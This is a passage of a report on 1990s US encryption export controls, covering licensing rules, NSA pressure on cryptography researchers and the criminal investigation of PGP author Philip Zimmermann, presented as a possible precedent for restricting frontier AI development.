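# US encryption export controls of the 1990s as a precedent for restricting frontier AI development

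## Encryption, export licenses and the main dates

US encryption export controls were the federal rules on whether products that scramble information could leave the country. Through most of the 1990s, they put strong encryption software in the same legal class as arms. A company could sell a program of any strength to customers in Ohio, but it needed a license to sell the same program in Germany, and it risked breaking the law by posting the program on an internet site that foreigners could reach. The government loosened the rules step by step and dropped most of them in January 2000.

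The encryption controls of the 1990s are relevant again because US officials applied export law to artificial intelligence (AI) models in 2025 and 2026. People who want to restrain the development of frontier AI models (the most capable general models at a given time) have reason to ask whether export controls also restrain what Americans build at home. Many documents from the encryption controls bear on that question.

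### What a key does

Encryption scrambles a message using a procedure, called the algorithm, and a key, which is a string of ones and zeros. The right key lets someone reverse the procedure. If the algorithm has no flaw, the only way to read the message without that key is to try one key after another until readable text comes out, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack.

Key length is the number of bits in the key, and it determines how much work an attacker must do to try every key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles that work. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys (65,536 times as many) and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys of 128 bits.

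By the middle of the decade amateurs could search the smallest of these sets, the 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of an expert committee's study of US cryptography policy, describes two such attacks. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, found the 40-bit key to a message recording an order, with a fictitious name and address, to the browser company Netscape's online shop. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single graphics computer worth $83,000. It tested more than 830,000 keys a second and could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken some 2,700 years, but purpose-built hardware was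 much faster. In July 1998 Deep Crack, a machine that the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation had built for the job, broke a 56-bit message in 56 hours. Searching all 128-bit keys was impossible then and still is.

These figures apply where sender and receiver share one secret key. Internet software generally used a second kind of algorithm, with one public and one private key, to send that shared key to a stranger. Public keys must be far longer to give the same protection because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts against them. A 512-bit public key was weak enough that US officials accepted it for export alongside a 40-bit shared key.

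### Why the NSA cared about products sold abroad

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and good encryption can make an intercepted message worthless. The agency dominated the field until the 1970s. Commercial demand then grew, and in 1977 the government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM design with a 56-bit key, for its own unclassified data and for any business that wanted it. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the cut clearly weakened the algorithm, while some other changes that the NSA suggested seem to have strengthened it. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used the standard, so businesses already had fairly strong encryption before the disputes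 of the 1990s began.

The committee found that the government had two purposes for the export controls. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose ground in the long run, but they wanted more time. The second was to watch and influence what companies developed, since any US firm that hoped to export had to bring its product to the government first. Clinton gave reasons publicly in the White House's *Encryption Export Policy*, a memorandum of 15 November 1996. He said that the use of encryption products abroad could harm foreign policy and national security, and that international criminals could use them against Americans.

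The controls could do little about the major powers, which built their own ciphers. They could affect the ordinary traffic of foreign companies and smaller governments, because US firms made over half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign vendors offered general-purpose software with built-in encryption. For these reasons, the National Research Council committee judged that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, though it thought low interest in security had also slowed it. Following the same reasoning, the government let companies export products that only confirmed a user's identity, or that served only banking transactions, under the lighter of its two sets of export rules.

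### How a license worked

Two sets of rules governed US encryption exports in the 1990s. The stricter was the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), through which the State Department applies the Munitions List, its list of military items that need a license to leave the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ran the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most encryption software stayed on the Munitions List until the end of 1996.

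The exporter of a Munitions List product, usually its manufacturer, applied to the State Department for a license. The NSA judged the effect on national security and the State Department weighed foreign policy, so an application could fail on either ground. The committee heard of a US bank that wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

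A company whose application was refused had few options. Officials did not have to give reasons, some of which were classified. No independent body heard appeals, the courts could not review the decision, and the department had no deadline. Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications within weeks. Vendors answered that they never applied when preliminary talks with the NSA went badly, and that the official count left out the time they spent negotiating product changes before applying. Both accounts can be true, so the approval rate is a poor measure of what the controls stopped.

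The EAR protected exporters more than the State Department's rules did. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and could refuse a license only on specific grounds, and a judge could review its decisions. It also had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether equivalent products existed abroad. Vendors therefore tried to move their products from the State Department's list to Commerce's, and the State Department ruled on these requests case by case.

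In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on a faster export review for some mass-market software. Products went to the Commerce Department if they used either the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with 40-bit keys. The State Department tested a product by sending the vendor sample data and a key, then comparing the vendor's encrypted result with the known answer. The committee could not find an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and supposed that it came from political bargaining. Many outside observers concluded that the NSA allowed the export only of encryption it could break. Software that firms deliberately weakened to qualify became known as export-grade encryption.

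Clinton's memorandum of November 1996 moved all non-military encryption to the Commerce list but kept much of the old treatment. In an executive order of the same day, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) determined that exports could do harm even where comparable products existed abroad, and so released Commerce from the duty to consider foreign availability. The order also let the State, Defense, Energy and Justice Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency review any application. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) generally required a license for every country except Canada, with about 40 days for processing. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) added that the transfer decontrolled none of the products.

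For two years firms could also export 56-bit products if they promised to work on key recovery. Key recovery was the later name for key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key so that the government can decrypt with legal authority. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) dropped that condition for 56-bit products, and its *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any strength to companies and individuals abroad.

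Export law also applies inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to a foreign national there is called a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. A conversation in a California laboratory can therefore require a license.

### The puzzle

Throughout the 1990s, Americans could legally make, sell and use encryption of any strength inside the United States. The National Research Council committee found no formal restrictions on the domestic market, and no practical ones on stand-alone security programs. But it concluded that export controls had weakened the encryption in many integrated products sold at home, such as browsers and operating systems, where encryption is one of many features. The Federal Bureau of Investigation, which supported the controls, told the committee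 in writing that they may well have slowed the spread of encryption products within the United States.

The committee's explanation was economic. US vendors made about half of their sales abroad. A second version with a different key length cost little to program, but the firm had to market, manufacture, support and maintain both products. Unless domestic customers would pay enough for a stronger version, it was cheaper to build one product that would pass export review and sell it everywhere. Firms also could not know in advance whether a design would pass, and the committee thought small companies without specialist lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

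The committee could not tell how much of the weakness in American products came from the rules and how much from lack of interest, because few people in the United States or elsewhere used encryption in the 1990s. If customers did not care, firms might have shipped weak products under any law. Some firms also seem to have misread the rules. One told the committee that it had removed every cryptographic function from a product, including identity checks that the rules exempted. Such mistakes still affected what companies built, but clearer guidance could have prevented them without any change in the controls.

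| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Congress passes the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the Munitions List and the ITAR. |
| 1992 | The government and the Software Publishers Association agree on easier export of mass-market software with 40-bit keys. |
| 16 April 1993 | The White House announces the plan for Clipper, a chip for encrypted telephones with key escrow. |
| January 1996 | The Justice Department closes its criminal investigation of Philip Zimmermann, author of the email encryption program PGP, without charges. |
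| 15 November and 30 December 1996 | Clinton orders non-military encryption off the Munitions List; State and Commerce rules carry out the transfer. |
| 31 December 1998 | The Bureau of Export Administration publishes its rule easing exports of 56-bit products. |
| September 1999 | The Clinton administration announces that it will lift most of the remaining limits. |
| January 2000 | The Bureau of Export Administration issues the rule that puts the announcement into effect. |

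### The evidence

The legal texts establish which acts inside the United States the rules covered, but not how people behaved, since people ignore some rules and follow restrictions that do not exist. The investigation of Zimmermann provides some evidence of behavior. It shows how far prosecutors would go against a programmer who gave his software away, although one case is not enough to show how many other programmers held back. With Clipper, the government openly tried to shape the domestic market through its own standard, and the outcome can be compared with the effects of the indirect pressure of export licensing.

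Shipped products are the most direct evidence of how the controls affected encryption, because anyone can check a program's key length. But it is hard to know what a firm would have shipped without the controls. Surveys and cost estimates from the period were meant to measure the difference, but many came from trade groups with a stake in the result, and the National Research Council committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The court rulings on source code as speech concern a separate question, how far the Constitution let the government go in licensing publication. The relaxation of the controls in 1999 and 2000 allows a before-and-after comparison, the closest thing in the record to an experiment, but online commerce was growing fast in those years and would have increased demand for strong encryption anyway.

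## The legal texts: what export law reached inside the United States

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 gave the President power to list "defense articles" and "defense services" and to require a license to export them. It also placed one duty on businesses that did not export. Anyone in the business of manufacturing listed articles had to register with the licensing office, according to *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), a U.S. Department of Justice legal opinion for the State Department.

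### Programs as arms, explanations as data

The State Department put encryption software on the Munitions List as a defense article in its own right. The entry, in the category for auxiliary military equipment, covered cryptographic equipment and software with "the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". It applied regardless of the customer, so a program for encrypting private letters needed an export license just as an army's cipher machine did.

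The ITAR used a separate category, "technical data", for information directly related to the design, manufacture or use of a defense article. A cipher program was a defense article, while an unpublished note on how to build one was technical data. The difference mattered because the ITAR defined export very broadly for technical data but exempted data that was already public.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) reviewed a State Department draft whose definition of export still applied, in substance, in the 1990s. Under the draft, people exported technical data if they sent or took it out of the country, or disclosed it to a foreign person "whether in the United States or abroad". An earlier draft had generally required that the speaker know, or have reason to know, that the information would leave the country. The revised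 draft dropped that condition, so explaining an unpublished cipher design to a Dutch colleague in Chicago was an export even if the colleague never went home.

Public-domain information, meaning what people could find at newsstands, bookstores and public libraries or get by subscription, did not count as technical data. Officials held that encryption software could not qualify for this exemption, however widely it circulated, because the exemption applied to data and they classified software as an article.

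In 1994, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several ciphers, and a diskette holding the same code. The department allowed the book but classed the diskette as a defense article, and Karn sued. In their brief, which a blog reposted as *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2013), the government's lawyers described encryption software in a heading as "a Defense Article, Not Technical Data in the Public Domain". They also argued that printing the code in a book did not change the status of the diskette.

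Officials were inconsistent about whether export controls covered explanations of a program as well as the program itself. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department about an encryption program he had written, a paper on the method, and instructions in English. In October 1993 the department told him that all of these were defense articles. After he sued, it wrote that it had meant only the two source code files. His lawyer, Cindy Cohn, argued in a brief that the ITAR definition of software included algorithms and design structures as well as finished code. In her 1996 ruling, *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Patel found the definitions of export and technical data clear enough but an exemption for academic material too vague.

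Through the 1990s, the Arms Export Control Act set a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for each willful violation. Honest mistakes were not willful, but a researcher who had asked for a ruling and then ignored it could hardly claim to have made one. The rules also applied to travelers with laptops. In February 1996 the State Department created an exemption for Americans who carried encryption software abroad for their own use, according to the index of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive*.

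### Books and websites after 1996

In November 1996 Clinton's Executive Order 13026 transferred encryption software to the Commerce Department, whose rules restricted publication less. Those rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), exempted publicly available software and technology, so the transfer alone would have freed any encryption program that its author had given away from export controls. To prevent this, Clinton ordered that encryption software not count as "technology". The Commerce Department's interim rule of 30 December 1996 then removed encryption software from the exemption for publicly available material.

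The department also wrote a special definition of export for encryption software. It covered shipping or transmitting the software out of the country and putting it on a website, file server or electronic bulletin board that people abroad could reach. Someone could post a program without a license by taking adequate precautions against foreign downloads. Under the rule, a download system would qualify if it checked that each requesting computer was in the United States, notified the user that export rules applied, and required the user to acknowledge those rules.

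Printed source code was not subject to the EAR, while the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM needed an export license. Commerce officials knew that a scanner could turn a page back into a file, and they reserved the option to control printed code that was easy to scan.

The posting rule applied even to programmers who had no interest in foreign readers. An American could still mail diskettes to other Americans or hand them out at a meeting. But anyone who wanted to share code online with colleagues in Ohio and Texas had to screen every visitor or apply for a license, whether the site was a student's home page or a company's. The same student could print the code and sell it in any bookstore. This distinction made little sense as a way to keep an algorithm from foreigners, who could buy the book and type in the code. It probably served to slow copying while letting the government avoid a fight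 over licensing books.

The rule protected teachers more explicitly. Americans needed a license to help foreigners develop encryption products abroad, but teaching or discussing cryptography in an academic setting did not by itself count as such help.

### Pressure on researchers, 1977 to 1982

The government had reason to be careful about regulating books and classrooms. In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods. NSA officials looked for ways to restrain them and found few in the law.

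In July 1977 the engineers' society IEEE was preparing for a symposium with several papers on new encryption methods when it received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer. According to Wallerstein (1982), *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Meyer warned that the speakers and the society might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. He gave only his home address, but he turned out to be an NSA employee. The letter had no legal force, but it led some graduate students to have their faculty advisers present their papers, to make sure that their universities would back them legally. The IEEE went ahead with the symposium, and the government took no action. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

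NSA officials also tried to influence research funding. In April 1977 two of them visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. NSF staff replied that they had checked two years earlier and found that no such directive covered research. The visitors then remarked that they "would have to get a law passed". This account comes from *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations based on a nine-month study. The committee found no law, policy or regulation that supported the NSA's claim.

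The NSF did agree to send the NSA grant proposals on cryptography for comment. In August 1980 it told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the public-key algorithm RSA, that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to pay for that work itself. Adleman said he would not take NSA money because he did not know what would happen if he refused to let the agency classify his results. The NSF approved his grant that December. According to Wallerstein, the award required him to submit any results that might need classification to the foundation and withhold them for up to sixty days during its review. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to this language for Adleman's colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated different terms.

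The government had one strong power over private inventors, but only over those who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of a defense agency decides that disclosure would harm national security. In April 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disobeyed it. The Patent Office did not give a reason, say how long the order would last, or tell him whether he could appeal. A group of inventors in Seattle received an order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell.

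After protests and press reports, the government withdrew the order against Davida in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the Seattle order himself after his reviewers disagreed, because he thought the agency should err on the side of national security in doubtful cases.

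Inventors without government ties seldom received secrecy orders. According to figures a Patent Office official gave in the subcommittee's hearings, printed as the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981), the office received 107,409 applications across all fields of technology in fiscal year 1979. It issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them for applications that already bore classification markings. An inventor could also avoid the Act by publishing instead of seeking a patent. Inman pointed out that no secrecy order would have been possible if Davida had published in an academic journal.

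In January 1979 Inman told an audience of military communications specialists that the government's legal means of controlling private cryptography were "sparse". He knew of no limits on publishing such work inside the United States or on exporting the publications. He thought this left the government with too little power, and he had indicated in an interview with the journal *Science* that the NSA would like authority similar to that in the Atomic Energy Act, which let the government classify private work on nuclear weapons. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), Congress had explicitly prohibited publishing information about diplomatic codes in a law from the 1920s. But no such law existed for cryptographic research in general.

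The NSA had no law to rely on, so it tried persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review of papers, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would return them promptly with any requests for changes. An author who objected could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he doubted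 that anyone could separate basic research from usable designs and feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the plan and raised concerns about two, which it settled with their authors. NSA officials still worried that a paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through. The low number of objections suggests that the agency had little to gain from stricter rules, at least in those first years. Cryptography was also unusually easy to monitor. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the work thoroughly. He doubted that these conditions held in other sciences.

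The House committee described export controls on technical data as "a vague but constant threat" to public cryptography. It based this judgment more on the vagueness of the rules and the NSA's warnings than on any known enforcement. It also cited a case from another field, in which the Commerce Department used its export rules in February 1980 to bar foreign scientists from a conference on new computer technology in California. Commerce officials relented after the State Department objected, but they set conditions on the technical data that could be shared there. A few such incidents are on record, but nobody counted the papers that researchers didn't write or the invitations that organizers didn't send because of the rules. That number can't be determined from the rules or the legal opinions about them.

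### The Justice Department's doubts

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises other agencies on the law, answered a question from President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press. It concluded that the ITAR, in its existing form, could not constitutionally restrict what private scientists told others about cryptography. A rule that requires permission before a person may communicate is a "prior restraint", which US courts presume to be unconstitutional. According to the summary that accompanies the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the ITAR lacked meaningful safeguards.

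The lawyers thought two changes might have saved the system for licensing such information. One was a more precise standard for granting and refusing licenses, and the other was a requirement that the government get a judge's prompt approval for each refusal. In its proposed revision of 1980, the State Department tried to narrow the rules instead of adding court review.

In its 1981 opinion, the U.S. Department of Justice found this an improvement but still too broad. The lawyers accepted licensing for people who contracted to help a foreign firm acquire military technology and for people who distributed data to promote a sale. On contracted help, they relied partly on a 1978 appeals court ruling about Edler Industries, an aerospace company convicted of sending technical data to a French firm without a license. The court agreed that the government could require a license for such help. But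 it ordered a new trial because it read the rules as requiring a license for data with both peaceful and military uses only if the exporter knew or had reason to know of a military purpose. The Justice Department lawyers objected to licensing people with no tie to a foreign enterprise who merely had reason to believe that someone might take the information abroad. By 1984, the Office of Legal Counsel still had serious constitutional concerns. Its examples of speech that the government could not license included a technical lecture at a university and an engineer's conversation with foreign friends at home.

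For nearly two years, most researchers did not know about the 1978 opinion. Neither the Justice Department nor Press made it public, and the general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with it. The House subcommittee printed it with the record of its 1980 hearings. The committee noted that the public members of the study group had still not received copies that September, although they were negotiating limits on publication with the NSA's general counsel. Researchers who heard that export law might apply to their papers could not cite the opinion in response.

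All of these opinions concerned information. In 1984 the lawyers added that they could not conceive of any constitutional way for the government to restrict the export of information already in the public domain. By that reasoning, Karn should have been free to export his diskette, because the code on it was already in print. He needed a license because the State Department treated software as an article rather than as information. The lawsuits of the 1990s were largely about whether that classification was lawful.

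### The attempt to control encryption at home

Controlling the encryption that Americans sold to one another required a new law, and the House Intelligence Committee tried to write one in September 1997. It replaced the text of the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, a bill to relax export controls, with a substitute that kept the controls and extended regulation to the domestic market. From early 2000, the substitute would have banned making, importing or selling any encryption product for use in the United States unless the product gave the authorities, with a court order, immediate access to the readable text. The EFF, which opposed the substitutes for that year's bills, calls them "Orwellian opposites" of the originals in its index. It lists tighter export controls, new import controls and compulsory surrender of keys among their contents.

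The plan failed in Congress. Later that month the House Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment 35 to 16, after software companies and civil liberties groups campaigned against it. The House was left with several committee versions of one bill, some relaxing controls and some tightening them. Gerald Solomon, chairman of the Rules Committee, said he would not send the bill to the floor without the domestic controls. The Congress ended in 1998 without a floor vote on the bill.

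The substitute is strong evidence that export law alone did not reach the domestic market, because its supporters would not otherwise have needed a new prohibition. They shared the FBI's aim of reading the messages of criminal suspects inside the United States. Export licensing could serve that aim only indirectly, by discouraging firms from building strong encryption into products for everyone. One failed bill does not prove that Congress would always refuse domestic controls.

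## The criminal investigation of PGP's author, 1993 to 1996

Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away in June 1991. PGP soon spread abroad, and for about three years federal investigators considered whether he had exported a munition without a license. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

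### Why Zimmermann released PGP and how it left the country

Zimmermann had worked for the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign in the 1980s. *The Early Roots of PGP* dates his interest in an encryption program to 1984, when he wanted to protect human rights work overseas and grassroots political groups. By his own account, he rushed to finish PGP in 1991 because of a nonbinding clause in Senate Bill 266, a domestic anti-crime bill. The clause said that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read their users' messages. In *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996), he said he had wanted Americans to have strong encryption "before it became illegal to use it". He made PGP free so that it would spread too widely to suppress. The clause failed soon after PGP's release.

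Zimmermann nearly abandoned PGP's release for a reason unrelated to export law. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), he recalled that a week beforehand he learned of Privacy Enhanced Mail, an email encryption standard backed by several large companies, and expected it to crush PGP. But it encrypted messages with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard, which he thought too weak, and he had already missed five mortgage payments to finish his own program.

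On 5 June 1991 Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends to put online. Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, a network for political organizations that activists around the world could reach. Kelly Goen posted it to Usenet, a system of internet discussion groups, and to many electronic bulletin boards around the United States. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". The label was only advice to readers and had little effect on how Usenet's computers copied the program, but Zimmermann, who had never posted to Usenet, thought it controlled where the message went. The release was not secret, and the following week *Boulder Man Wants to Keep Out Hackers* (Danish, 1991) described the program in a local newspaper.

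Volunteers in several countries then offered to improve PGP. Their version 2.0 came out in September 1992 with far more features, in about ten foreign languages. Peter Gutmann and Branko Lankester, two programmers outside the United States, did much of the work. The Customs Service took an interest shortly after that release, according to Zimmermann's 2001 account. By then PGP had developers and users abroad, so action against its American author could not have withdrawn it.

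### What the investigators looked into

The Customs office in San Jose, California, ran the investigation, and William Keane, an assistant US attorney there, oversaw it. In September 1993 the case went to a federal grand jury, a panel of citizens that can demand documents and decides whether to bring charges. Zimmermann (1993), in *PGP Customs investigation subpoena*, reported Customs' explanation that the State Department had recently ruled that PGP could not be exported.

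The grand jury issued subpoenas to two software publishers. ViaCrypt, in Phoenix, was about to sell a commercial version of PGP under a license for the patented RSA algorithm, which Zimmermann had originally used without a license. The subpoena required ViaCrypt to produce all its records since 1 June 1991 on international distribution involving PGP, Zimmermann or anyone acting for him. Austin Code Works, in Texas, planned to publish Moby Crypto, a collection of encryption source code by Grady Ward.

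In *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs*, Markoff (1993) reported that both publishers, ViaCrypt and Austin Code Works, said they had no plans to sell abroad. ViaCrypt's contract with Zimmermann required it to obey the export controls. Shari Steele (1993), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said that Austin Code Works had told Customs agents it would not release Moby Crypto outside the country. Most of Moby Crypto's code had already appeared in print. According to a fax that Ward (1993) sent to the NSA, one of its employees had also telephoned Austin Code Works with concerns about the program's export. ViaCrypt's president, Leonard Mikus, thought the investigators were "more concerned with our intentions than what we've done".

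The subpoenas are therefore evidence that export enforcement reached firms selling to Americans. They are weaker evidence that officials meant to stop domestic sales, because a prosecutor tracing how PGP got abroad would naturally ask its publishers for records.

On 9 November 1994, Zimmermann landed at Dulles airport, near Washington, after a speaking tour in Europe. According to Stay's *Cryptic Controversy* (1997), a Customs agent searched his luggage and questioned him at length about illegal exports. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the export rules, Zimmermann said that he repeatedly asked for a lawyer and that the agents refused. His lead lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote to the magazine *Wired* that Customs had promised Zimmermann similar treatment every time he came home.

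### What prosecutors would have had to prove

To convict Zimmermann, prosecutors would have needed to show that PGP was a defense article, that posting it amounted to exporting it, that he was responsible for the posting, and that he had acted willfully. The State Department's ruling supported the first point. Officials rejected the view, held by many software developers, that the public-domain exemption covered a free program like PGP.

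No court had decided whether putting a file on a computer in the United States was an export. In letters to journalists, collected as *Dubois' correspondence*, Zimmermann's lawyer argued that an indictment would be an attempt to establish for the first time that it was, and that Congress, not prosecutors, should make such new law. The State Department had already sided with the prosecutors. In December 1994 one of its officials told another programmer that he had exported a defense article by posting an encryption program to international newsgroups, even though it was free.

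Because Zimmermann's friends had uploaded PGP, Dubois expected the government to allege a conspiracy to export. He did not think it would prosecute Zimmermann simply for developing the software, which was legal.

Willfulness may have been the hardest element to prove. In *Re: CJR returned to sender*, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list of encryption activists, Hal Finney (1995) quoted an appeals court decision requiring proof, under an earlier arms export law, that a defendant "voluntarily and intentionally violated a known legal duty". Finney, who was not a lawyer, thought a good-faith effort to follow the rules would be a strong defense. The "US only" label could have helped either side at trial, because it suggested both that Zimmermann knew about the export rules and that he had tried to follow them.

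Zimmermann's account of his intentions changed once he was safe from prosecution. In 1995 his lawyer, Dubois, wrote that Zimmermann had meant PGP for US citizens. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted it to spread worldwide, and that saying so during the investigation would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. He could have hoped for foreign users and still tried to keep his own posting legal, though prosecutors could have pointed out that Peacenet had readers abroad. The 2021 statement makes what he and his lawyer said between 1993 and 1996 poor evidence of what he wanted.

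Zimmermann would have faced 51 months in prison if convicted, according to Weise's Associated Press report *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program* (1996).

### Why the government closed the case

On 11 January 1996 Michael Yamaguchi, the US attorney for northern California, announced that he would not prosecute "any individuals" over the June 1991 Usenet posting. The U.S. Attorney's Office (1996) declined in its press release to comment on the reasons. The phrase "any individuals" also covered a second person under investigation, whom the defense lawyers never named.

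Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, offered several guesses about why the government did not prosecute Zimmermann. Zimmermann might not have broken the law. The government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. It might also have wanted to avoid a public argument over whether citizens have a right to private communication. Simson Garfinkel, who had written a book about PGP, told Weise that prosecutors wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial while keeping everyone else scared.

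Prosecutors also faced a deadline. According to Alan Westrope, in *Re: Phil Zimmermann/Amnesty International?* (1995), Dubois had said on a radio show that they had until June 1996, five years after the posting, to bring charges. Another member of the mailing list believed the limit was three years. If Dubois was right, the government dropped the case about five months early, so it did not simply miss its deadline.

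Of these explanations, the fear of losing on the export question best fits what officials did next. By closing the case they avoided a ruling, and they continued to treat posting as an export. *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996) quotes Keane telling the *Washington Post* that there was no change in law or policy and that anyone planning to put encryption online had "better check with the State Department first". That December the Commerce Department wrote the prosecutors' theory into its new rule on posting. This explanation is an inference from the sequence of events, and the weak evidence on intent would have been reason enough to drop the case.

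### How PGP reached foreign users after 1993

The investigation did not halt work on PGP. In 1994 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began distributing a free version that settled the dispute over the RSA patent. MIT restricted downloads to try to keep the program in the United States, but Dubois wrote in 1995 that these measures had worked no better than the "US only" label. MIT's approach resembled the precautions that the Commerce Department later accepted. A careful American distributor could thus stay within the rules while foreigners continued to get the software.

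MIT Press tested the rules more directly by printing PGP's entire source code as a book. Zimmermann wrote in his *Author's preface to the book "PGP Source Code and Internals"* (1995) that it would be politically difficult for the government to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. MIT's book went further than Schneier's textbook, which the State Department had already cleared for export, because it contained all the code needed for a working copy of PGP, in type that a scanner could read.

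MIT Press asked the State Department on 24 January 1995 to confirm that the book was outside its control. When no answer came, it wrote again, saying it would publish unless the department replied within ten days. It still had no reply when the book came out in March. Zimmermann said in his declaration that he had heard informally that the State Department, the NSA and the Commerce Department could not agree on the question.

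The book went abroad without their agreement. Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, began scanning it to reconstruct the program. In *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995), he noted that the book's foreword warned that export might be illegal, and that international booksellers seemed to ignore the warning.

By 1997 the legal position was clearer, because the Commerce Department's rules exempted printed source code. Zimmermann had founded a company, PGP Inc., which published the code of version 5.0 in 12 volumes. Goldberg (1997) reports in *PGP 5.0 source available (but not online yet)* receiving a set from a company representative at a Cypherpunks meeting at Stanford that July. A bookstore in Mountain View, California, sold copies by mail. Activists carried the volumes, some 6,000 pages, to Norway and scanned them, according to the Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*.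 One of them, Schumacher, said that Zimmermann and PGP Inc. had no part in the project. The company did publish tools that made printed code easier to scan.

*Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) reported on 13 August that about 80 volunteers had proofread the scanned text and that the program compiled. The books had gone on sale in mid-June, so the export rules delayed a lawful foreign copy by about two months and required a great deal of tedious work from the activists. A company selling a commercial product could hardly have relied on volunteers to rebuild every new version.

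### Evidence that the investigation deterred people

Fear of prosecution shows most clearly in Zimmermann's 1994 preface, where he thanked Gutmann and Lankester for their work on PGP but left out Hal Finney, another volunteer on version 2.0. He explained in a later footnote that naming Finney had not been safe because he lived "within easy reach of US prosecutors". Yet Finney was willing to discuss the law in public, and in 1995 he wrote about willful violations on the Cypherpunks list under his own name.

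Zimmermann censored himself as well. On his European tour he discussed public policy and avoided technical matters, including how to use PGP. Dubois contrasted him with other American cryptographers, who routinely gave technical talks abroad and had not felt "the chill of an investigation" that might end in a felony indictment. Zimmermann told a House subcommittee in October 1993 that, on his lawyer's advice, he would not answer questions about the case (*Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, 1993).

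Supporters expected Zimmermann's defense to cost more than $100,000 before lawyers' fees. His lawyers gave hundreds of hours, mostly without pay, and people around the world contributed to a defense fund. A programmer without that support would have had reason to avoid the risk. Keane's parting advice to consult the State Department left that risk in place.

All of these documents concern people who had already worked on PGP or were defending its author. These people changed what they said in public and whom they credited, and the program continued to improve. None of the documents identifies a programmer who abandoned a project because of the investigation. Garfinkel's claim that the government wanted people scared was an interpretation, and no official confirmed it.

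### Evidence that it made PGP more popular

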